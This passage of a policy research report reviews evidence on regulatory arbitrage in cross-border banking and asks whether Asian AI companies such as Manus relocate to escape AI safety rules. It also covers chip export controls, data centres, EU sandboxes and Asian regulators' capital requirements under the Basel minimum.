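| Transparency of banks' accounts | +1.60 | −0.93 |
| Supervisors' powers | +1.29 | −1.15 |

In all three rows, strict rules at home pushed lending out more than strict rules at the destination kept it away. This matters because a government that wants to undercut its neighbours can change only the rules at the destination. But limits on banks owning non-financial companies had a larger effect at the destination than at home.

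Houston and colleagues found that differences in regulation had a far stronger effect on lending to rich countries and to countries with strong property and creditor rights. Creditor rights are what a lender can do when a borrower goes bankrupt, such as seizing the collateral. In a simpler test that looked only at borrowing countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in creditor rights was associated with about 6 percentage points more lending growth a year. In the same test, moving from the strictest to the most lenient rules on bank activities was associated with 2.61 points more. A government that wanted foreign lending probably had more to gain from improving its bankruptcy law than from loosening its bank rules.

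### Did the rules move the money, or the money the rules?

A link between light rules and foreign lending could also arise because lending leads to lighter rules. A country in a lending boom might relax its rules because its banks are doing well and lobbying hard.

Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which are facts about a country that help shape its rules but shouldn't affect foreign lending in any other way. They predicted each country's rules from facts such as its latitude, ethnic diversity, income inequality, how long it had been independent, and whether its central bank supervised the banks. The predicted rules were still associated with lending, and the effects were somewhat larger than before. They also compared changes in rules with changes in lending about two years later and found the same pattern.

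This evidence is not conclusive. Income inequality, for example, could plausibly affect foreign lending directly, and the researchers don't claim that their instruments are the best possible. The surveys are also coarse, because regulators' reports at three points in time stand in for twelve years of rules.

A more basic problem is that the study's methods try to isolate the effect of rules on lending by removing any effect of lending on rules. In a race, governments would change their rules in response to lost business, so the better the methods work, the less the study can reveal about a race. Its sample is also of limited help for Asia, because Japan is the only one of the five Asian countries among the 26 lenders. The figures include no lending by Chinese, Korean, Singaporean or Indian banks.

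### Which office made the loan

The lending figures in that study show the bank's nationality and the borrower's location, but not which of the bank's offices made the loan. The office matters because a foreign branch is part of the parent bank and mostly follows home rules, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company that follows host rules. If a German bank lends from Frankfurt to a company in a lightly regulated country, German rules still cover the loan.

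Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2019), in *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border syndicated loans*, raised this objection and answered it with data on individual loans. Several banks make a syndicated loan together, and the records name the office that each bank used. Between 1995 and 2016, about 12% of the cross-border lending in their sample went through foreign subsidiaries. The subsidiary's country had lighter capital rules than the parent's for 12.7% of loans through a subsidiary in the borrower's own country, and for 30.6% of loans through a subsidiary in a third country. If those shares hold by value as well as by number, about 2% of all the lending went through a subsidiary with lighter capital rules than its parent.

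The rules may still have influenced where banks lent from, even though the total was small. Among the countries where a bank already had an office, it was more likely to lend from one with lighter capital rules. This was true in every year from 1999 to 2007 but in no year from 2008 to 2014. Houston and colleagues studied almost exactly the years in which this pattern appeared.

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues offer two explanations for why this arbitrage disappeared. Offices in lightly regulated countries may have been unable to go on lending after the financial crisis, or regulators may have begun to watch their banks' foreign business more closely. If the crisis was the cause, arbitrage could return once the weaker lenders recover, but if closer supervision stopped it, governments can limit arbitrage without making their rules identical.

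American banks behaved similarly, with some odd exceptions. Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, followed the most internationally active US banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013. A bank typically had a 4.9% chance of entering a new country. One step up in the strictness of the country's capital rules cut that chance by 0.3 percentage points, and one step up in disclosure and outside monitoring cut it by 1.3 points.

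Strict capital rules in a host country did not necessarily stop American banks from lending there, because they could lend directly from the United States, outside the control of the host's regulator. Where the host's capital rules were one step stricter than the American ones, these direct loans grew 5 to 6 percentage points a year faster, which roughly doubled their average growth rate.

Temesvary also found that American banks were much more likely to enter countries with strict rules on diversification, though their offices then lent less. This doesn't fit well with the idea that banks were simply looking for light rules. Temesvary tested 16 measures of regulation and market structure one at a time and printed only those with a statistically significant effect, so readers can't see how often the rules had no significant effect.

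### Harmful and benign arbitrage

When a bank moves business from a strict country to a lenient one, it may be engaging in either benign or harmful arbitrage, which look the same in lending figures. In benign arbitrage, the home country's rules block sound and profitable business, so the bank does it elsewhere. It may even improve the foreign bank it buys by bringing better managers and stricter supervision from home. In harmful arbitrage, the bank goes abroad to take risks that its home regulator would rightly forbid, and leaves depositors or taxpayers with the losses.

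Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 cross-border and 7,297 domestic bank takeovers from 1995 to 2012. In the cross-border deals, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries of the banks they bought. In an earlier draft with the same title (Karolyi and Taboada, 2013), when the gap in activity restrictions between two countries was one standard deviation wider, roughly the difference between Australia and India, the buyer's country accounted for 34% more of the other country's bank takeovers. Takeovers between any two countries are rare, so this raised the average share only from about 0.7% to 0.9%.

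In a summary of the published paper, Taboada reports that strict rules at home drove the deals more than lenient rules at the destination did. Buyers did not seek out the weakest regulators. Most of the lending figures fit this finding, which is bad news for a government that hopes to attract buyers by cutting its rules.

The case that the arbitrage is benign is based mainly on share prices. If banks from strict countries were buying banks in lenient ones to take reckless risks, the shares should fall. In the draft, the acquired bank's shares rose by an average of 12.6% in the five days around the announcement if the buyer came from a stricter country, and by 4.5% if it did not. That raw difference could be due to chance, but a smaller one remained after Karolyi and Taboada controlled for other features of the deals. The combined value of the two banks also rose more when the buyer's home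 rules were stricter. Shares in rival banks did not fall, which they might have done if investors expected the deal to destabilise the market.

However, share prices measure what shareholders expect to gain, and shareholders can gain from risks that harm others. Suppose a bank's owners have $4 at stake, and the bank makes a loan with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12. On average the loan loses $1. But the owners can't lose more than their $4, so on average they gain $3, while depositors or the government that insures them lose $4. The share price should rise. If a capital rule made the owners put up $12, the loan would lose them $1 on average, so they would turn it down.

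An acquired bank's share price would be expected to rise whether the regulatory arbitrage was benign or harmful. Its shareholders gain mostly from the price the buyer offers, and a buyer that expected to profit from weak supervision would also offer more. Rises in rival banks' share prices are ambiguous too, since they may occur because investors think those banks will be bought next.

Karolyi and Taboada also tested for systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads from one bank to the rest. For each rival bank, they measured the average share return on the stock market's five worst days of each year, and found no sign that these returns got worse after takeovers by banks from stricter countries. But this measure also comes from share prices, so it can easily miss a danger that investors have not noticed. The average return on the worst days was −1.12% in 2003 and −4.09% in 2008. If investors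 in 2003 had understood the risks that banks were building up, the 2003 figure would probably have been worse.

Studies that measure risk more directly are less reassuring. *When the cat's away the mice will play*, by Ongena, Popov and Udell, examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 companies in 16 countries. Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home had laxer lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. This is hard to explain as banks looking for sound business abroad, because the finding concerns the quality of the loans.

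Evidence from the US also suggests harm. Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020), in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, studied where US banking groups placed their subsidiaries between 1995 and 2013. A group had an average 7% chance of having a subsidiary in any given country, and this rose by 1.2 percentage points if the country's regulation was weaker by one standard deviation. When groups had subsidiaries in such countries, the same difference in regulation raised a measure of their own potential losses by 11.8% and their contribution to the risk of the whole US financial system by 9.8%.

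Whether arbitrage did harm seems to have depended on how well the bank's own risk managers and home supervisors were watching it. Frame and colleagues found that banks with strong risk management were more likely to set up in lenient countries, but that the extra risk came mainly from banks with weak risk management. Ongena and colleagues found laxer lending abroad mostly where home supervisors were less effective. The two answers may therefore both be right, about different banks. Takeovers may also do less harm than other kinds of expansion, because a buyer has to persuade shareholders and usually two sets of regulators, but the evidence on takeovers is divided. Karolyi and Taboada cite a study by Carbo, Kane and Rodriguez of 165 mergers in the European Union, which found that buyers gained from public safety nets such as deposit insurance.

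### When one country tightens its rules

Most of these studies compare countries, but a sharper test is to look at what happens within one country when its rules change. British regulators have set capital requirements separately for each bank, and adjusted them over time, since the first Basel standard. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) used these adjustments to study how tighter requirements affected lending.

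Banks that had to hold more capital lent less, including the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which had the same regulators. The British branches of foreign banks, which those regulators did not cover, lent more and replaced about a third of the lost lending, so total lending still fell. This could happen without any bank moving or any foreign government changing its rules.

Two-thirds of the effect survived, so the British requirement still worked. But it put British banks at a disadvantage in their own market, which gives them a reason to lobby against it. In a follow-up, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), the same three economists concluded that preventing this kind of arbitrage would take international cooperation. For example, regulators can agree to reciprocate, so that when Britain raises its requirement, the German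 regulator applies it to the British branches of German banks.

The same pattern appears in a wider sample that includes all five of the Asian countries. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action* (Reinhardt and Sowerbutts, 2016) covers 38 economies from 2005 to 2013. After a country tightened its capital rules, foreign banks' lending to its companies and households grew 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points faster per quarter. The effect was largest, at about 3.3 points, for banks that lent through branches or directly from home, and it disappeared for banks that lent only through subsidiaries.

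They found no such increase when a country tightened its lending standards, for example by capping the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the house. Such a rule covers every loan in the market, so foreign banks gain no advantage over domestic ones. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, since a duty to label content for local users resembles the mortgage cap, while a duty on training resembles the capital requirement.

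Tighter rules at home don't always push lending abroad. Euro-area banks lent more abroad when their home governments tightened mortgage caps or capital buffers for particular sectors. But when governments raised capital requirements for the whole bank, the banks cut their foreign lending too, because those requirements also covered foreign loans. *Post-crisis International Banking* (Ichiue and Lambert, 2016) lists tighter regulation among the possible reasons why foreign bank lending stopped growing after the crisis, although earlier studies of arbitrage suggested that tighter regulation would increase it.

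The International Banking Research Network made the broadest effort to measure these effects. Researchers at 15 central banks and two international organisations ran comparable tests on their own countries' bank data. In their summary of the results, *Cross-Border Prudential Policy Spillovers* (2017), Buch and Goldberg found that rules sometimes affected lending in other countries, and that the direction depended on the rule and the bank. On average, the effects on loan growth were not large. This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, since single studies can find strong arbitrage by certain banks under certain rules even though little lending moves in total.

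### Most countries tightened their rules anyway

Houston and colleagues found that most countries restricted banks' activities more tightly in 2006 than in 1999. If governments had been competing to attract banks, their rules should have become lighter. Some of the sharpest tightening was in Vietnam, Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and Costa Rica, developing countries that might have been expected to want foreign lending most. A few countries eased their restrictions, including Mexico, Belgium, Oman and Romania.

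Of the 120 borrowing countries, 114 changed at least one type of bank regulation over the period, so nearly all of them had an opportunity to loosen their rules.

Banks moved money towards the countries with lighter rules while most countries, including some of the poorest, were making their rules stricter. In a general race to the bottom, most countries would have ended the period with lighter restrictions than they started with. Competition may still have made some governments tighten less than they wanted to, and one or two of the countries that eased may have been responding to a rival. A country could also have tightened its limits on activities while its supervisors became more lenient in practice.

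## Whether AI developers move to countries with lighter rules

AI companies move around Asia, but most of the moves journalists have documented were to get chips, investors, customers, land or electricity. There appear to be no studies of AI developers like those of banks. The evidence consists of a handful of cases, and no company in them clearly left a country to avoid a safety requirement.

### What can move and which rules follow it

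An AI company can move its legal headquarters, its researchers, its training runs or its data centres. It also chooses which countries to launch its products in. Different rules apply to each of these.

| What moves | Rules that apply after the move | Does moving avoid AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company and tax law in the new country; sometimes the old country's rules on investment and technology exports | No, if the company still serves users in the old country |
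| Research staff | Employment and immigration law in the new country; China also restricts some transfers of talent and technology | Rarely, because the safety rules mostly leave research alone |
| Training runs | Law where the computers are, and US rules on the chips | Rarely, because the duties begin when a developer offers the model to users |
| Data centres | Local planning, power and tax rules, and US rules on the chips | No, because AI safety rules don't cover the buildings |
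| Product launch | Rules where the users are | Yes, but the company gives up those users |

None of the five countries ties its main safety duties to where a model is trained, although training looks like the easiest activity to move away from strict rules. China's rules on training data apply only to companies that offer a public service there. Korea uses the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models its strictest duty covers, but the duty applies to models that affect Korean users, wherever they were trained. A Korean company that trained such a model in Malaysia would have to give the Korean government the same risk report. Governments therefore have almost nothing to undercut yet, so a race to the bottom over training rules would have to concern future rules.

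### Rules on services follow the customer

In February 2025 Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, China, had stopped new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea while it dealt with breaches of Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in late April. DeepSeek would still have had to comply if it had moved its head office to Tokyo, because the law applied to Korean users' data. Korea's requirement to label AI-generated content works the same way.

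The regulator had much less control over the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone in Korea could still download and run them on their own computer.

A developer can avoid a country's rules by staying out of its market. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 and still did not offer them in mainland China a year later, probably in part because of China's approval process and tension between Washington and Beijing. Apple has too many customers in China to withhold the features for good, but a small startup might well decide that entering Korea was not worth the work of complying with its rules.

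Even if it moves its head office, a company that sells in many countries has to work out what each one requires. A lawyer at Linklaters told Nikkei Asia in 2024 that this would become a problem if 15 or 20 Asian countries passed markedly different laws.

### Manus

The best-documented move is that of Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and web browsing. The company began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, laying off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

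The company did not publicly explain the move, and reports suggest different reasons. Malay Mail (2025) described speculation that it wanted to get round American export controls on chips. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) mentioned American limits on investment in Chinese technology firms. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* pointed to tightening regulation in China as well as geopolitical risk.

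Of these reasons, only tightening Chinese regulation could involve AI safety rules, and those rules are a poor explanation for the move. Butterfly Effect could have stayed in Beijing and avoided China's safety assessment by selling Manus only to foreigners. The move makes more sense as a response to Chinese rules on exporting technology and data, or to American rules on Chinese companies.

In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain and Manus would stop operating in China. China's commerce ministry began investigating in January and said companies must follow Chinese law on outward investment, technology exports and data transfers. On 27 April China's top planning agency prohibited the sale in a one-line statement that gave no reasons.

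Meta gave way, and in October Butterfly Effect announced that it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In June the company had reportedly been considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would help it list in Hong Kong.

Chinese officials still had power over a company that had moved its headquarters and most of its staff out of China. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, thinks they disregarded the Singapore address and considered where the early research took place, who built the product and who would end up controlling the technology. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, files the order under rules on foreign investment, and safety requirements played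 no visible part in it.

Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. China Economic Review (2026), in *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, reports that a Singaporean minister, Chee Hong Tat, said a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate. China then tightened its control over outward investment from 1 July. Advisers told Lim and Loo (*China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, 2026) that the rules would change how Chinese firms operate abroad more than deter them from going. An entrepreneur who works with Chinese AI founders said the founders already knew that Chinese law on talent and data exports would still apply to them in Singapore.

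Kam warns that South-East Asian countries need common expectations to prevent "an AI race to the bottom". Kam proposes a checklist covering who controls a company, where its chips come from and where its data goes. These items mostly concern investment screening and export controls, and a country could do badly on them while requiring plenty of safety testing.

### Other moves to Singapore

The founders of Tabcut, an AI startup that moved from Hangzhou to Singapore in March 2024, had more obvious reasons to move than lighter rules. According to Telecomlive's *China’s AI startups head to Singapore in pursuit of global growth*, they had struggled to find venture capital in China, and in Singapore they could reach foreign investors and customers and buy Nvidia's latest chips.

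Other companies say they come for engineers or for stable government. Fortune (2026) quotes a founder who says hiring the best engineers is the hardest part of the job and praises Singapore's universities. It also quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong calling the country stable and predictable. Predictable rules can attract companies even if they are strict. Singapore's AI rules are both predictable and light, so it is unclear from its popularity which matters more.

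Asia Times includes "fewer domestic regulatory hurdles" among the reasons Chinese firms relocate, but that could mean almost any kind of regulation. Meanwhile, Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China. China's AI rules are strict but mostly don't apply to research, so this is only weak evidence that strict rules don't deter people.

### Chips

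American chip controls have a much clearer effect on where Chinese developers train their models. The controls stop them from importing Nvidia's best processors, so some rent the processors in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted this too, by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that American regulators use for chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for training a leading model.

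Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, though the model was already late, partly because American companies have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. By comparison, China's safety assessment eventually took only weeks for most leading models. A developer would lose much more time in a country with neither chips nor strict safety rules than in a country with both.

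A Chinese company cannot avoid the American rule by opening a foreign office, because the rule counts a customer as Chinese if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China. The rule therefore covers Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but perhaps not a startup whose parent company has genuinely moved to Singapore. If so, the rule gives Chinese founders a new reason to move their companies' legal seat. Access to finished models has been easier. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Google were supplying their models to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

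The same American rule also made Singapore less attractive to non-American developers. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. It did not add them for Japan, Korea or India. The United States can therefore change which Asian countries are good places to train a model, even if none of those countries changes its own rules.

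### Data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, largely because they use so much electricity. Many developers built instead in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Malaysia has since overtaken Singapore as the region's fastest-growing hub, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). This is regulatory arbitrage, but the pause on approvals had nothing to do with AI safety, and Singapore had no strict AI rules for developers to escape.

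Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, Lee (2026) expects further growth to depend on land, power and related infrastructure for sites that use several hundred megawatts each. Local opposition could also slow growth, since Johor residents have held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre complex.

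Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the American chip rule threatens Malaysian data centre projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. In November President Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga Research, quoted by Xinhua, estimates that only about 36% of the big American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move home, because users need servers nearby and American power is scarce. It thinks the plan could affect about 10% of the capacity planned in Malaysia. If a restriction by the companies' own government would affect only about a tenth of planned capacity, a new AI testing duty in Malaysia would probably affect less.

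Korea has attracted data centre investment despite having an AI law. In October 2025, ten months after the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, Amazon's cloud business announced at least $5 billion of further investment there. India has competed on tax, with a February 2026 budget that offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Companies don't always build what they announce, and a company that only rents out computers has few duties under any of the five countries' AI rules.

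### Shopping between sandboxes

A company may be able to choose its regulator without relocating. Regulatory sandboxes let companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before launching it, and the EU's AI Act required every member state to set one up by August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, predicts that companies will practise "sandbox arbitrage" by applying to the country where they expect the easiest time.

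The EU left most details of its AI sandboxes to national governments, which want to attract AI companies and had little common guidance when they started. Ahern expects the sandboxes to differ in their expertise, their entry conditions and how they interpret the law. A company has little reason to prefer its own country's sandbox, because it can sell throughout the EU once it meets the AI Act's requirements. A regulator could therefore attract applicants by seeming friendly to the industry.

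This is a reasoned prediction, not a measurement, because many countries were still planning their sandboxes when Ahern wrote. Spain's pilot had received 44 applications and accepted 12, but those figures don't show whether the applicants had considered other countries. Ahern also cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology after governments introduced sandboxes for it. Investors may like lenient regulators, or they may only like regulators who explain the rules.

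Ahern gives several reasons why companies may not bother with sandboxes. A sandbox can't suspend most laws or certify that a product complies. A company gets a report that may speed up its later assessment, but it may have to show officials its algorithms and trade secrets. Companies are likely to shop around between countries for a sandbox only if the report becomes valuable. This is even less likely among the five Asian countries, because passing a test in Singapore does not give a company access to the Korean or Indian market.

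### What a proper study would need

Existing surveys, including Startup Alliance's in Korea, cover companies' complaints and intentions, not whether a law made them leave. No public dataset appears to record both which AI companies moved in 2025 and 2026 and which safety rules they faced before and after.

A study as good as the bank studies would need the dates of rule changes, a measure of what companies did, and a comparison group that the rules did not affect. Databases such as Global Trade Alert already record the dates of many government measures. Researchers could track where startups register their parent companies, where they advertise research jobs, and how soon they launch products in each country. For Korea, the comparison group could be software startups that don't use AI.

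Suppose 4% of Korean AI startups moved their legal seat abroad in the year before the AI Basic Act took effect and 7% in the year after. That looks like an effect of 3 percentage points. But if the share of other software startups that moved also rose, from 3% to 5%, then 2 of those points probably came from something that affected both groups, such as a shortage of capital. The effect of the Act would be:

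(7 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 1 percentage point

Even a difference of 1 point might be due to chance, because random variation would often produce one that large with 1,000 startups in each group. The study would also have to allow for companies that left after the Act passed but before it took effect.

Researchers could not run this study well yet. Few countries have binding AI rules, and data from 2026 would probably understate the effect of Korea's Act because the ministry is refraining from most fines. The American chip rule would be easier to study because it took effect on a known date and affects some companies much more than others. Researchers could measure how much of their training Chinese developers move in response, which would at least provide a comparison for the effect of a safety rule.

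## What Asian bank regulators did once there was a shared minimum

Few governments have had to decide how to respond when AI developers leave for lighter rules. Bank regulators have faced a similar decision about banks for decades, and since 1988 they have had a shared minimum. Asian regulators mostly set their requirements at or above it, but some let banks fall short of it for years while the official figures looked healthy.

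### Why regulators wrote a minimum

In the 1980s regulators in several rich countries wanted their banks to hold more capital. Banks and politicians at home objected that a country that raised its requirement alone would lose business to foreign competitors. According to a draft paper by the political scientist Walter (2014), *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, regulators sought a joint increase to get around this objection. If every major financial centre raised its requirement together, no bank could complain that its foreign rivals faced a lower one.

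Britain and the United States agreed on a common standard in 1987 and then put pressure on other countries, especially Japan and France, whose banks had less capital. The pressure came partly from the possibility that they would shut out foreign banks whose home regulators did not adopt similar requirements. Japanese and European negotiators won significant concessions in return. Japanese regulators also found the agreement useful at home because they could cite it against opponents of higher capital requirements.

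The threat of exclusion can remove a country's incentive to loosen its rules. In the two-country example, a country that loosened its rules alone could gain 1 unit, but it would end up worse off if its strict neighbour then shut out its companies and it lost more than 1 unit as a result. A large Japanese bank would probably have lost far more by being shut out of London and New York than by holding a few more percentage points of capital.

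A shared minimum also protects a country that wants to be stricter than its neighbours. If every rival keeps to 8%, a regulator that requires 10% puts its banks' capital requirement at most 2 percentage points above their rivals'. The negotiators of the 1980s gave this little thought because they didn't expect any major country to go beyond the minimum.

### Countries that went beyond the minimum

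Many smaller countries went beyond the Basel minimum. Walter used data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and national regulators to count the countries whose total capital requirement exceeded Basel's 8%. The last column covers requirements for Tier 1 capital, the higher-quality part of a bank's capital.

| Year | Countries counted | Required more total capital | Share | Share that required more Tier 1 capital |
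|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | 32 | 33% | 17% |
| 2001 | 123 | 52 | 42% | 14% |
| 2003 | 123 | 52 | 42% | 4% |
| 2006 | 132 | 53 | 40% | 8% |
| 2010 | 132 | 53 | 40% | 10% |

By 2010, 53 of 132 countries required more total capital than the minimum, and almost none reported requiring less. This is surprising under the race-to-the-bottom theory, which predicts that governments will cheat. The figures barely changed during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and countries that started above the minimum tended to stay there.

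In the table, 40% of countries required more total capital than the shared minimum in 2010, but only 10% required more Tier 1, the higher-quality kind. Many of the stricter governments therefore let banks meet the extra requirement with weaker forms of capital, such as long-term debt, which protects depositors only once a bank has failed. Walter calls the pattern stable for both measures, but the share of countries requiring extra Tier 1 fell from 17% to 4% in four years before it partly recovered. The share requiring extra total capital rose between 1999 and 2001, but this is weak evidence about competition because 25 countries joined the sample in those two years.

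The stricter requirements were most common in poorer countries, and Walter offers several reasons. Governments that could not afford to rescue their banks had good reason to make the owners put up more money. Lending is also riskier in poor economies because they are often volatile. Some governments may have set a high ratio to make up for supervisors who could not find out what the banks were doing, as Walter thinks Mongolia did when it announced requirements above Basel's. A high requirement can therefore be a sign of weak supervision, so the 53 countries did not necessarily all have strict regulators.

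### Singapore's retreat from 12%

Singapore is the clearest Asian case of a strict regulator under pressure. In 1992 its monetary authority required local banks to hold 12% capital, all of it Tier 1. The Basel minimum was 8%, of which only half had to be Tier 1. Local bankers complained that the rule lowered their return on equity (profit divided by the owners' stake) compared with foreign banks.

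Suppose a bank has $100 of risk-weighted assets and $12 of capital, and earns $1.20 a year. Its return on equity is 10%. If the regulator halves the requirement, the bank can replace $6 of its owners' money with borrowed money. At 3% interest this costs $0.18, so profit falls to $1.02, but the owners now have only $6 at stake:

$1.02 ÷ $6 = 17%

The owners also bear more risk, so they are not necessarily better off. A loss of $3 would take a quarter of the capital in the first case and half in the second. Investors should want a higher return for that risk, so the bankers' complaint was weaker than it looks from the two percentages. But bankers still compare headline returns, and many are paid based on them.

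Between 1998 and 2007 the Monetary Authority of Singapore halved its Tier 1 capital requirement. After the global financial crisis the Basel Committee raised its international minimum, and Singapore raised its requirement too.

| | Singapore's Tier 1 requirement | Basel minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| 2007 | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Since 2015 | 8% | 6% | 2 points |

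Singapore's common equity requirement, at 6.5% against Basel's 4.5%, is also 2 points higher. So is its total requirement, at 10%.

The history fits the idea that competition makes regulators less strict but doesn't bring them all the way down to the minimum. Walter takes the cuts as a sign that even a government known for its independence from business would struggle to keep its requirements far above the minimum in a global market. The cuts also began during the Asian financial crisis, when a regulator concerned only with safety would more likely have raised requirements.

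But the evidence is circumstantial. In the same years, Singapore opened its banking market further and moved from uniform rules towards judging each bank's risks, which could by itself justify a lower general requirement. Those reforms were partly meant to develop the country as a financial centre, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from that of a sincere change of mind about how to supervise banks.

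In the last two rows of the table, Basel's Tier 1 minimum rose by 2 points and Singapore raised its requirement by 2 points too, although its existing 6% requirement already met the new minimum. This suggests that Singapore's regulator may have been aiming for a margin over its rivals. If so, raising a shared minimum can raise requirements even in countries already above it. But one case is weak evidence, and Singapore's officials had also just watched a financial crisis, so they might have raised the requirement anyway.

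### What six Asian regulators require

Japan was the only Asian country on the Basel Committee in 1988. Others adopted its standard voluntarily during the 1990s, and China, Hong Kong, India, Korea and Singapore joined the Committee in 2009. Their current minimum requirements, before buffers, are close together.

| | Common equity | Tier 1 | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basel minimum** | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |
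| **China** | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| **Hong Kong** | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |
| **India** | 5.5% | 7% | 9% |
| **Japan** (banks with foreign operations) | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |
| **Korea** | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |
| **Singapore** (local banks) | 6.5% | 8% | 10% |

The five countries this report compares require 5.2% common equity on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points, and none is below the shared minimum. It is much harder to say what they would have required without the minimum, but Japan, whose banks had little capital in the 1980s, was one of the countries whose requirements Britain and the United States set out to change.

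Japan's row does not apply to banks without foreign branches, which follow a separate domestic standard that requires core capital of 4%, under its own definition. The Basel minimum was written for banks that compete internationally, so a government can meet it and still set looser rules for all its other banks.

Regulators can also require more than their headline ratios show. Hong Kong sets additional requirements for individual banks. Korea's headline ratios equal the minimum, but WatersTechnology's *BCBS Publishes Assessments on Argentina and Korea* reports that some Korean rules were stricter than the Basel framework when the Committee reviewed them in 2016.

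China went furthest beyond the minimum, then delayed part of its plan. In August 2011 its banking regulator announced that banks would need 5% common equity, and that the five largest would need a further 1%. It also announced a minimum leverage ratio (capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights) of 4%, compared with Basel's 3%. The largest banks had until the end of 2013 to comply and the others until the end of 2016. As the economy slowed, the government pushed the common equity deadline back to the end of 2018, even though Chinese banks already averaged 10% common equity in 2012.

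Walter interviewed Chinese officials and bankers about why China raised capital requirements early and later retreated. Local governments had borrowed heavily from banks after 2008, and many officials doubted that they would repay, so extra capital was a precaution. Officials also worried that the United States and Europe might not carry out the new Basel rules, and did not want to give them an excuse. By 2013 that danger had receded and growth had fallen, so China had less reason to be early. On this account, the fear that other countries would not follow the rules pushed China's requirements up, while the later retreat had mostly domestic causes.

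### Why some were stricter

Memories of a banking crisis do not explain well why some of the six regulators set stricter rules than others. Korea, which suffered one of the worst crises of 1997, requires only the minimum, while Singapore, which came through with much less damage, requires the most.

State ownership is a slightly better explanation. Governments own most of the large banks in China and India, and a state-owned bank can't credibly threaten to move abroad. Its capital also comes largely from the government, which may see less point in fighting over the requirement. But Singapore's banks are mostly owned by shareholders other than the government. State ownership also gives a government a reason to hide its banks' losses.

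Japan may have stayed at the Basel minimum because its companies depend on bank loans. Companies that borrow mostly from banks tend to support the banks' argument that higher capital requirements reduce lending. Walter notes that in Basel negotiations, Japan and several European countries have opposed large increases in capital requirements, and that they have declined to go beyond the minimum. But Chinese and Indian companies also borrow mostly from banks, and both countries exceed the minimum.

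A reputation for safety could be worth money to Singapore, which manages the savings of wealthy foreigners. Swiss banks seem to benefit in this way, and even small ones that are exempt from Switzerland's strictest rules hold more capital than they must. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, ed., 2020) finds that regulators in poorer countries also adopt Basel standards partly to reassure foreign investors and regulators, even where local banks are small and the standards fit them poorly. Three days after sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards.

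Reputation can also encourage a race to the bottom, because a bank that is confident in its strength may hold less capital than its rivals to show that confidence.

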